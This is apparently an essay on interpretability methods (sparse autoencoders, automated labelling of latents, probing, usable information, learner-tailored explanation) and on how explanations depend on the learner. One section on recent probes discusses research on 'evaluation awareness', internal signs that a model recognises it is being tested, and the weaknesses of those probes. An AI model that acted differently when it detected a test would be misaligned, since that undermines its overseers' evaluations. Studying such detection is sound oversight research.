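The entries of f are called latents, and the function σ keeps them from being negative. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises too much activity among the latents, so training leaves most of them at zero for any given input. A popular variant, TopK, drops this penalty and keeps only the k largest latents. Both versions produce a dictionary of directions, one for each latent, and a record of when each latent is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a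 latent that represents Albert Einstein.

The rebuilt activations can differ from the real ones enough to hurt the model's performance. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment that ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million latents. Its performance fell to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. A learner who studies only the dictionary will not learn what it leaves out.

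A sparsity penalty can also make a dictionary divide activations in unhelpful ways. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary could have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, or nine, one for each combination. A blue square activates two of the six latents but only one of the nine, so the penalty favours the larger dictionary, although the six latents are the more basic description. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only learns to reconstruct activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

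The dictionary also depends on the SAE's training data. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general text tended to lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them. They also stress that an SAE describes activations but not how the network's parameters compute one from another.

### Where the reader comes back in

None of these formulas contains a term for the learner, but people can rarely use the resulting numbers as an explanation without further work. *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025) divides the work into four stages: deciding what kind of explanation to produce, locating a concept in the model, verifying that the concept influences the model's behaviour, and translating it into a form people can interpret. The first and last stages depend on who will use the result, while the other two concern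 only the model.

An attribution for an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 numbers, so researchers turn it into a picture so that people can read it. For a network that grades diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues laid the attributions over a grey version of the scan, with positive ones in green and negative ones in red. The picture indicated that the network focuses on the boundaries of lesions, which is useful to someone who can recognise a lesion. They also considered the viewer in their advice on baselines. Random noise and a black image both show no objects, but they note that a black baseline may give cleaner pictures of edges.

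Somebody has to decide how many training examples to show when using influence functions, and how large a dictionary to use when training SAEs. Leask and colleagues used dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents on the same layer of GPT-2, an early language model, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task. A small dictionary may have one latent for mathematical text in general, while a large one may have latents for particular kinds of mathematical text.

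### Labels and the model that reads them

An SAE's latents have numbers but no names. To name one, someone has to look at the passages where it is active and describe what they have in common. This is too much work for people when there are 100,000 latents or more, so researchers have language models do it.

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the basic procedure in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). GPT-4 received passages of text and the activations of one GPT-2 neuron on them, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. Then a model given only the description predicted the neuron's activation on each word of other passages. The description's score measured how well these predictions correlated with the real activations.

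Researchers now apply the same two steps to SAE latents, often with a simpler test. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses detection scoring, in which a model reads a description of a latent and 200 passages, half of which activate the latent, and predicts which ones do. Random guessing would score about 0.5. The descriptions scored 0.72 on average, with a quarter below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. A latent described as responding to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases scored 0.865.

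This is a quality score R in Pfau's sense, and its learner is the model that is given the description. A model trained on many court judgments can use that label. A person who has never seen a legal citation might do little better than chance, and a lawyer might do better than the model. If a researcher generates several descriptions and keeps the one with the highest score, the result is a learner-specific explanation, tailored to a language model that is not the intended audience. The varied set of learners that Pruthi and colleagues recommended for testing explanations would be a better test of a label meant for everyone.

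Leask and colleagues provide an example in which the writer and the reader are the same model. They trained a second SAE on the directions in a first one to break its latents into simpler parts. The parts of the Einstein latent, for example, included scientists, famous people and words that start with a capital E. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, wrote descriptions of the latents and of their parts. It was then given the descriptions of one latent's parts and asked to pick that latent's description from five options. It was right 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. This shows that GPT-4o-mini can match the descriptions to each other, but not that another reader could, and this test does not compare the descriptions with activations. The second SAE also accounted for only 55.47% of the variation in the first one's directions.

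The choice of passages also affects the score. Detection scoring uses equal numbers of passages with and without the latent active, but most latents are rarely active. Suppose a latent is active in 1 passage in 200, and a reader using its label correctly identifies 95% of the active passages and 95% of the inactive ones. The reader scores 0.95, but in ordinary text the latent would be active in only about 9% of the passages the reader picks out.

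A good label score is also weak evidence about the model being explained. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts and selections of data. More data did not reliably improve the label scores and sometimes lowered them. Choosing the training activations for variety gave better label scores than choosing them at random in 79% of matched comparisons, but random choice generally preserved the model's behaviour better. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing, can still yield latents with plausible descriptions, a result that Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) cite as a warning in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*.

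### The case for one explanation

According to what philosophers call the ontic view, an explanation simply states facts about a mechanism, so differences between readers should affect only how one presents it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a version of this view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that trained networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a network is therefore well defined. They treat people's ability to understand these explanations as a separate conjecture, and hold that the field's success depends on it.

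Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that was trained to add numbers on a circular scale, as on a clock face, and learned a method based on Fourier transforms. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect. The example fits this view because the network uses that method regardless of who studies it. But a full explanation of the method is useful only to readers who know some trigonometry, so even here the facts about the mechanism don't determine what to tell a particular reader.

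A second argument for a single explanation is that different networks may be arriving at the same representations, as Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They gave images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, listed each item's nearest neighbours in each model, and measured how much the lists overlapped. The overlap with vision models was greater for better language models. If this trend extended to every capable learner, an explanation in terms of the shared representation would suit them all. However, the highest overlap was only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that is a lot.

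Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common similarity measures rise with network size even without a real increase in agreement. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence on measures of overall structure disappeared, but the agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. This still gives Huh and colleagues some support, but agreement about which items are similar does not determine which features to explain them with. For example, rotating all of a network's activations changes every feature direction but leaves every item's neighbours unchanged. Agreement among networks also does not show that people represent go positions in the same way.

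### Explanation as an answer to a question

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen took the opposite view in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He held that an explanation answers a why-question, and that the same words can express different questions. A question has a topic, the fact to be explained; a contrast class, the alternatives the asker has in mind; and a relevance relation, which determines what sort of factor counts as an answer. "Why did the bot play here?" may mean here rather than in another corner, or here rather than one point to the left.

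The methods above fit this analysis closely. Integrated gradients explains why the output is F(x) as opposed to F(x′), the output at the baseline, so a different baseline gives different attributions. The choice between the three families determines what counts as relevant. A player who asks about a move probably wants to know which stones mattered, while a developer who suspects a fault in the training data wants to know which games did. Bilodeau and colleagues make much the same point when they advise defining the question before choosing a method.

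Van Fraassen's account supports tailoring explanations to the question more directly than to the person. Two professionals who ask the same question with the same contrast in mind can often share an answer. But he judged answers against the background knowledge accepted in the context, which differs between a beginner and a champion.

### Same data, different features

The ontic view would favour a single explanation more strongly if methods that study the same mechanism found the same parts. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training pairs of SAEs on the same model and the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting point. They matched latents across the two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder, where 1 means the same direction. Two SAEs with 32,000 latents, trained on the small language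 model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two with 131,000 latents, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents have good labels, such as the one for Supreme Court citations. Its closest match in the other run had a similarity of about 0.10, and the description of that match scored only 0.56. A learner who studied the second dictionary would probably never encounter the feature. An older type of SAE gave more stable results than TopK. Longer training increased the overlap between runs, while larger dictionaries overlapped less.

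Changing the dictionary's size also changes its content. Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find "canonical units", a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. They compared GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, and 657 latents in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's errors rose about twice as much as the larger one's, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. But a large dictionary contains features that break down into simpler ones, as the Einstein latent shows. They concluded that no single size gives a unique and complete list of features.

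The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for the model Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). An SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared only 2% of its features with the reference, and one trained on 50 million shared 29%, yet both rebuilt the activations nearly as well as the reference did. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two such SAEs will come to agree as the data grows, but the proof assumes, among other conditions, that all the best possible solutions have the same features, which may well be false.

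Gerasimov and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature from one run reappeared in another about 75% of the time on average. Their dictionaries, with about 16,000 latents, were smaller than those of Paulo and Belrose, and they compared only the decoder directions. Most features appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The stable features accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct the activations and predict the next word, while the unstable ones responded more often to surface details such as parts of words. Deleting unstable features did less damage than deleting stable ones, even when four times as many were deleted to compensate for their being active less often.

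The unstable features were not random either, since together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, though each SAE divided it differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly reports that broad groups of related features may be more consistent than single features, often fewer than half of which reappear when the starting point changes. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs, kept the most stable, and trained a new SAE from them with almost no loss of accuracy, which gives an explainer who wants one dictionary for everybody good reason to do the same.

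These results allow more tailoring to the learner than the ontic view suggests. When two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, faithfulness is no reason to prefer either, so the explainer can choose the one that suits the learner. The tailoring is mostly limited to details, because the features most important in GPT-2 tended to appear regardless of the starting point.

### Networks larger than anyone's understanding

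Interstice's worry about go bots applies more generally, including to tailored explanations. A useful network will always be larger than a person's understanding of it, so an explanation has to leave something out, and what it leaves out may matter. In the GPT-4 experiment, even 16 million latents lost much of the model's ability, and nobody could study that many.

One reply is that some questions do not require anyone to understand the whole network. A program called a model checker could in principle prove that a network never produces a certain kind of output. The proof would cover the entire network, but people would need to understand only the property being proved and the software that verifies the proof. It is still a conjecture that such proofs are feasible for large networks. Other questions may require understanding only a small part of the network. Sharkey and colleagues mention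 a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent that identified grammatical sentences more accurately than a standard dataset's labels did. They add that, more often than not, no latent or small set of latents corresponds to the concept someone wants.

A related reply is to keep only the part of the model's knowledge that people can understand, and to act on that part alone. This is most plausible for knowledge of how the world works, where a partial theory can still be valuable. It is less plausible for skill at choosing actions. The rules of go, for example, fit on a page, so there is almost nothing to learn about how the game works, but the best play may be far beyond what people can follow. Most of what KataGo has learned is skill at choosing moves.

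## Probes and information that depends on the reader

Pfau wrote that probing "could maybe be called learner-specific", but did not explain the "maybe". A likely reason is that a probe is itself a learner. Its results depend on what it can compute, so two probes can get different results from the same activations. But researchers usually choose a probe for its simplicity, not for its resemblance to anyone who will use the result, so probing is rarely specific to the intended learner.

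### Training a linear probe

The simplest probe is a linear classifier. To find out whether a go network's activations distinguish living groups of stones from dead ones, a researcher would collect labelled positions, run the network on each, and record the activation vector h at one layer. The probe computes

softmax(Wh + b)

For each possible label, the probe computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and the softmax function turns these sums into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights W and constants b to minimise the average of −log(probability given to the correct label), without changing the network. The researcher then tests the probe on positions not used in training.

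Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained probes of this kind on the layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier. A probe on the input was wrong 99% of the time, and a probe near the output was wrong 31% of the time. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the input because each probe received only one number per channel, which reduced a photograph to three numbers. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six successive layers that each had 1,024 channels.

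They also probed a handwritten-digit recognition network before training it. Its random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A probe can therefore do better on a network's activations than on its input even when the network has learned nothing.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's success comes from the probe's own learning. They studied ELMo, an early language model, using probes that label each word's part of speech. For comparison, they built a control task in which every distinct word was randomly given one of the same 45 part-of-speech labels and kept it wherever the word appeared. These labels follow no rule of English, so a probe can get them right only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the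 control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes label parts of speech almost equally well, but the 1,000-unit probe can memorise nearly anything, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising the word. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang preferred to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

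Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that the best possible solution to a control task is a look-up table. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found another problem. Its method scored 74.48% on random labels, so it looked like the least selective probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The random labels depend only on the word, and a good representation contains the word's identity, so success on a control task depends on the representation as well as the probe.

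### The data-processing argument

Pimentel and colleagues also made a more basic argument. They proposed that probing should estimate mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing a representation R reduces uncertainty about a property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Under this definition, the most accurate probe is always the best one, however complex it is, because it gives the tightest estimate. The definition also removes the distinction between the representation holding the structure and the probe learning the task.

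The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that no computation on data can increase its mutual information with anything else. BERT, another early language model, computes its representations from the sentence alone, so they cannot hold more information about grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences get the same representations, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, so they cannot hold less either. In that case, under this definition, even a perfect probe would reveal only facts about English and nothing about BERT.

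The same reasoning applies to go. The board determines which move KataGo's network prefers, so by this measure a beginner who looks at the board already has all the information about that move. Because the measure ignores the reader, it cannot show what an explanation adds.

In practice no probe is perfect. Pimentel and colleagues trained powerful probes in eleven languages and compared BERT with fastText, which represents a word the same way in every context. For parts of speech, BERT did better in five languages. In the other six, the estimated gain was slightly negative, which the theory rules out. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited data, so even here the result depended on what a real reader could learn. They concluded that researchers should work on defining "ease of extraction", and named one recent paper as a possible attempt to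 do so.

### Usable information

That paper was by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), who, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined information relative to a class of readers, V. Each reader f in V takes an input x and gives a probability to every possible label y. The class's uncertainty about Y is the lowest average loss that any of its readers can achieve, or get arbitrarily close to:

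H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the readers see no input. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The class V must allow readers to ignore the input, so that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible reader, usable information equals mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues' argument therefore applies to a reader with unlimited computing power.

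For example, let A and B be independent fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and let the label Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The best prediction without seeing the flips gives each label a probability of ½ and has a loss of 1 bit. The two flips together determine Y, so the Shannon (mutual) information between the pair and Y is 1 bit.

A logistic reader, which is a linear probe for a two-valued label, gives Y = 1 the probability σ(uA + vB + c), where σ is a smooth function that turns any number into a probability. Its average loss is convex in u, v and c, so any point where the slopes for all three are zero is a minimum. When u = v = c = 0, the reader assigns probability ½ on every input. Its errors (the probability minus the label) on the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are then +½, −½, −½ and +½. The slope for c is proportional to the sum of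 all four errors, the slope for u is proportional to the sum where A = 1, and the slope for v is proportional to the sum where B = 1. All three sums are zero, so the reader cannot reduce its loss below 1 bit and extracts 0 bits.

A reader that can also use the product AB does much better, because Y = A + B − 2AB. It can assign Y = 1 the probability σ(k(2A + 2B − 4AB − 1)), where the expression multiplied by k is +1 when Y is 1 and −1 when Y is 0. Its loss is log₂(1 + e^(−k)), which approaches 0 as k grows, so it extracts 1 bit.

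Now suppose a network's hidden layer computes the product and outputs the three numbers A, B and AB. The usable information in bits is then:

| Reader | From A and B | From A, B and AB |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the first number | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic | 0 | 1 |
| Logistic, and can multiply | 1 | 1 |

The layer creates a full bit of usable information for the logistic reader, but none for the reader that can already multiply or the reader that never uses the product. Xu and colleagues give decryption as a practical case. A coded message and its plain text have the same mutual information with any fact, but the plain text is far more useful to a human reader.

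This gives one concrete version of the quality score R. Let Y be the model's output, V the class of functions the learner can compute, and e the information the explanation provides about each input. Then R(M, L, e) = I_V(e → Y). In the example, the learner who can multiply needs only A and B, while the logistic learner also needs AB.

The score depends on the choice of loss as well as on the reader. A linear rule that answers 1 unless both bits are 0 is right three times out of four, yet it adds nothing to the usable information score, because the loss from its confident wrong answers outweighs the benefit of the right ones. Usable information also does not account for how many examples a reader needs in order to learn. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, acknowledge this and point to an alternative method that counts the bits needed to describe the probe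 along with the labels. The omission is serious for human learners, who have limited time to study.

Hewitt and colleagues replied to Pimentel and colleagues that estimating mutual information was never the goal of probing, and that a choice of V is a hypothesis about how a model encodes a property. They also extended the theory to measure what a representation adds to a baseline. Their method trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the representation together, then subtracts the first score from the second. Suppose a representation records part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb. A probe might score lower on this representation alone than on the word alone, but the representation adds the information that the word lacks. For a learner-specific explanation, the natural baseline would be what the learner already knows.

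### Recent probes of language models

What a probe detects also depends on its training data. Several groups have looked for "evaluation awareness", an internal sign that a language model recognises a test. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), a standard probe classified 94.5% of ordinary prompts as tests after researchers rewrote them in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, because the probe had learned the format. The error rate fell to 7.2% when the training data separated format from context.

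Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied a simpler method, which subtracts a model's average activations on prompts framed as ordinary use from its average on prompts framed as tests. The resulting direction is scored by how well it separates other prompts of the two kinds. Noël combined six framings of each kind into 36 pairs and applied them to the same tasks. Across four models of different sizes, the correlation between score and size was +0.94 for one pair and −0.82 for another with the same test framing. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Noël designed the 36 pairs, so another set might give a different percentage. However, two published studies that disagreed about how scores change with model size both reported trends within the range these pairs produced. Noël presents the results as a criticism of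 the method, and they do not show that models fail to notice tests.

Probes can also pass demanding checks. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities a user's query requires, along three dimensions. The probes got all three right for 94.02% of queries. Methods that used only the query's text reached 83% to 86%, so most of that success did not require the model's activations. On 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording, however, the probes scored 60.45% and the best text-only method 38.64%, so the activations evidently contain usable information that those methods could not get from the text. The controls in *Refit the Probe* (2026) gave an even clearer result on parity, which extends exclusive-or to longer strings of bits. Probes read the answer from the networks' activations with at least 99.97% accuracy, while control probes trained on shuffled labels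 stayed at about 50%.

A model may not use the information that a probe finds. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that detects whether statements are true, and found that the features most closely aligned with its direction were not necessarily those that drove the model's behaviour. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a similar gap in networks that process balanced brackets, where researchers can calculate every relevant variable exactly. An accurate fact that a model stores but does not use could mislead someone who wants to predict the model, though it could still be worth learning for someone who wants to know about the world.

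A common remedy is to intervene on the model's activations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues removed the direction a probe had found and measured how much the model's performance changed. In more ambitious tests, researchers map parts of a network's activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm, swap those parts between inputs, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

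But interventions also require a choice of reader, because someone has to decide which maps to allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. They also found maps that perfectly matched language models with random parameters to an algorithm for a task those models could not do. Linear maps avoid this problem but may miss anything the network encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to choose between the two kinds of map. Their result is a causal form of Pimentel and colleagues' problem, and Pimentel is an author of both papers.

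### From linear readers to people

A successful linear probe shows that a linear classifier can use the information, but not that a person can. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a lion, shown once as a picture and once as a page of hexadecimal code. The code contains more information, but a person would recognize the danger in time only from the picture. ResNet-50 processes an image into a form that is easier for a linear classifier to use but useless to a person. A person can easily name the object in a photograph, but could do nothing with the 2,048 numbers that the last probe received.

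The failure of a linear probe also does not show that people would fail. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones. People also easily understand exclusive-or as "one or the other but not both", although a logistic reader extracts nothing from the same two bits.

A language model that answers questions is also a reader. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) reports that a linear probe on Qwen3.8 27B correctly identified 66.7% of the time which of three levels of emphasis a word carries, using information that the model did not report when asked. In *Structured but Silent*, after seeing four examples, Llama 3.1 8B classified 68.04% of the queries correctly in words, compared with 94.02% for the probes. A learner who only asks the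 model may therefore miss information that a probe can find.

A successful probe on KataGo would give a go professional only a list of weights and the information that some property is present. It would also work only while KataGo was running, because it needs KataGo's activations, whereas knowledge extraction should leave the player able to manage without the program. Someone would still have to turn the probe's direction into positions or words, as researchers have done with concept vectors from AlphaZero. To calculate in advance how much a player could use, researchers would have to specify V for that player, including which shapes the player recognises, how many moves ahead they can read and how much they can memorise.

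## Explanations fitted to a modelled learner

An explainer who knows which shapes a go player recognises and how far ahead the player reads can use that knowledge to choose what to show. The explainer first estimates what the player believes about the bot and how the player generalises from examples. The explainer then predicts what the player would believe after each candidate explanation, and picks the one that should bring those beliefs closest to the truth. Afterwards, the explainer compares the player's answers on a few test positions with the prediction, and corrects the estimate before choosing again. Zhu, Liu and Lopes assumed that the explainer knows the learner's algorithm exactly, but the methods below have to estimate it or train a stand-in for the learner.

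### Bayesian teaching

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, express the choice of an explanation in one formula. The target Θ is what the learner should come to believe about the model, such as how it will classify an image. The explainer chooses an explanation x from a fixed set Ω with probability

P_T(x | Θ) = P_L(Θ | x) P(x) / [sum over x′ in Ω of P_L(Θ | x′) P(x′)]

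The term P_L(Θ | x) is the learner model, which predicts how strongly the learner will believe Θ after seeing x. The explainer can use the weight P(x) to favour explanations that are simple or take little effort. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that in a certain kind of position a go bot protects its weakest group, and the explainer wants two pupils to learn this. Mina thinks the bot probably takes the largest open area, and Paul thinks it probably answers the opponent's last move. Each gives the true rule a probability of 0.2, their own favourite 0.7 and the other's favourite 0.1. The explainer can show one of two positions. The table gives the (invented) probability of the bot's actual move if each rule were true:

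| | Protects weakest group (true) | Takes largest area | Answers last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Position 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Bayes' rule multiplies each prior belief by the probability in the table and rescales the results so they add up to 1. After position 1, Mina's belief in the true rule is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.07 + 0.08), or 0.52. After position 2 it is 0.22, because the bot's move there also fits the rule she already favoured. Paul's belief in the true rule is 0.22 after position 1 and 0.52 after position 2. The pupils' average belief in the true rule is 0.52 if each sees the better position for them and 0.37 if both see the same position, so the tailoring gain is 0.15.

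If there is time for two positions, the best lesson is the same for both pupils, so the gain disappears. One position of each kind brings both pupils to 0.67, while two of the first kind would bring Mina to only 0.64.

An explainer can always choose the explanation with the highest probability, or can draw one at random using the probabilities in the formula. In the example, random drawing shows Mina position 1 about 70% of the time. Yang, Folke and Shafto note that most methods take the maximum, and warn that an explainer with a wrong learner model will then keep choosing badly. They argue that random drawing can then give better results on average. If the explainer in the example mistakes Paul for Mina, taking the maximum leaves him at 0.22, while random drawing brings him to 0.31 on average. But if the pupil really is Mina, random drawing lowers her average from 0.52 to 0.43. The loss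 is as large as the gain, so random drawing is better on average only if the explainer misidentifies the pupil more than half the time. A stronger reason to draw at random is that the explainer sometimes tries explanations with low ratings in the model, and can then see whether those ratings are right.

Checking the learner model is central to the proposal. According to Yang, Folke and Shafto, every explanation method has a learner model, even if its designers never wrote one down. RISE, for example, masks parts of an image to find the important regions, and scores each mask by passing the masked image through the network under study. In effect, it treats the viewer as a copy of that network.

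They want designers to state the learner model explicitly and test it on the intended users by comparing its predicted responses with their actual ones. The test should include explanations that the model expects to be harmful, because otherwise a model that predicts success for everyone could look accurate. It should also cover what users believe beforehand and how they change their minds. They cite evidence that people learn more from information that supports their beliefs than from information that contradicts them. If Mina learns this way, position 1 will change her beliefs less than Bayes' rule predicts.

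No single learner model is likely to fit everybody, so they suggest a separate one for each class of user, such as AI engineers and clinicians, while keeping the target and the candidate explanations the same. They also acknowledge that researchers rarely test the parts of an explanation method separately.

### Training an explainer through a simulated student

Bayesian teaching selects from a list of ready-made explanations, whereas Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) train the explainer in *Learning to Scaffold*. They build on the test by Pruthi and colleagues, which scores explanations by how much they help a student network predict a teacher network's outputs, and adjust the explainer to raise that score.

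Their explanations are highlights that show how much each word of a text or patch of an image matters. The highlights come from the teacher's attention heads, which determine how much each part of the input draws on every other part. The teacher for one task had 48 heads. The explainer gives each head a weight, adds up the weighted results and turns the sum into highlights. Only these weights change, not the teacher.

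Training involves two nested problems. In the inner one, a student with parameters θ learns from the teacher's outputs and highlights:

θ*(φ) = the θ that minimises the average of L_sim(S_θ(x), T(x)) + β L_expl(E_S(x), E_φ(x))

Here S_θ(x) and T(x) are the outputs of the student and the teacher. E_φ(x) is the teacher's highlights, which depend on the explainer's weights φ, and E_S(x) is the corresponding highlights from the student. The first term penalises the student for giving different answers from the teacher, and the second for attending to different parts of the input. In the outer problem, the explainer looks for the weights that produce the best student:

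φ* = the φ that minimises the average of L_sim(S_θ*(φ)(x), T(x))

This average is over other examples, on which the student gets no highlights.

Training a new student to completion for every change in φ would take far too long. Fernandes and colleagues instead update the student by one step, calculate a further trial step, and work out how a small change in φ would have affected the student's error after that step. By the chain rule, the slope of the outer loss is

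−ηβ × [∂²L_expl / ∂φ∂θ] × ∇_θ L_sim

where η is the student's step size and ∇_θ L_sim comes from the other examples. A head therefore gains weight if highlighting what it attends to would have moved the student's parameters in a direction that reduces its error. The procedure then discards the trial step, updates φ and continues with the next batch.

The first task was to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The table gives the percentage of new reviews on which the student agreed with the teacher, as the median of five students:

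| Explanations during training | 500 reviews | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.0 | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| Attention, all heads equally | 83.0 | 85.7 | 90.1 |
| Learned weights | 91.5 | 92.6 | 92.8 |

A student trained on 500 reviews with learned highlights did much better than one trained on 2,000 reviews without highlights. The advantage was smaller in other tasks. In an image task with 9,000 training images, students reached 85.96% with learned weights, 85.92% with equal weights and 85.20% without explanations. In a third task, estimating the quality of machine translations, a simple gradient method slightly outperformed the learned weights on the largest training set. Results in that task also depended heavily on how the explainer limits its weights. With the standard version, which sets most weights to zero, students'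 scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the teacher's. With a version that spread some weight over every head, the correlation was 0.74, lower than the 0.77 for students without explanations.

Training fits the explainer's weights to one kind of student. The weights then stay fixed, so everyone gets the same highlights. Giving these highlights to students with other architectures, as Pruthi and colleagues recommended for testing explanations, would show how much the benefit depends on the architecture of the student used in training.

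### Deciding when to explain, and how

A language model can predict a student's response more directly, from a few examples of the student's work. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) paired a teacher, Flan-T5-XL, with a smaller student, Flan-T5-Large. The student answered questions that require background facts, and normally wrote out its own reasoning first. For a limited share of the questions, the teacher could replace this reasoning with its own explanation, which gave useful facts or steps without stating the answer. The student got 58% of the questions right with its own reasoning and 63% when it always had the teacher's explanation.

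To choose which questions to explain, the teacher imitated the student on each new question, guided by a few examples of the student's answers with and without help. It estimated the student's probability of answering correctly without help (c_pre) and with help (c_post), then explained the questions with the highest expected utility, c_post − c_pre. Explaining only 20% of the questions in this way raised the student's accuracy by up to seven points. Accuracy peaked at 71% when the teacher explained 40% of the questions, compared with 63% when it explained all of them.

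Explaining less can work better because the teacher's explanation sometimes spoils an answer that the student would have got right. When Saha and colleagues ranked the questions by the student's actual probabilities instead of the teacher's estimates, accuracy peaked at 81%. If this is roughly the share of questions that the student gets right with at least one of the two explanations, then its accuracies of 58% with its own explanations and 63% with the teacher's imply that it gets 40% right whichever explanation it sees (58 + 63 − 81). The teacher's explanations would then correct the student's answers on 23% of the questions and spoil them on 18%.

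The teacher knew the correct answers when it made these choices. When it had to rely on its own answers, the improvement at 20% fell to at most two points. With a much stronger teacher, LLaMA-65B, and LLaMA-7B as the student, the improvement was up to five points (p = 0.02). The need for correct answers matters less when the aim is to convey what the teacher does, because its outputs are the right answers by definition.

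Saha and colleagues next tried to adapt the wording of the explanations. They gave the teacher examples of human explanations that had changed this student's answer from wrong to right, and asked it to explain new questions in the same way. Compared with a teacher that had seen random human explanations, this added two points at the 20% level and raised the peak to 72.63%. The LLaMA pair improved by 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). They concluded that the effect may be small.

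Even a clear improvement would not have shown that tailoring was the cause. Explanations that correct one student's wrong answers may be better than random ones and might help any student. A better test would also give each student some explanations that the teacher wrote for the other. If tailoring matters, students should do best with their own.

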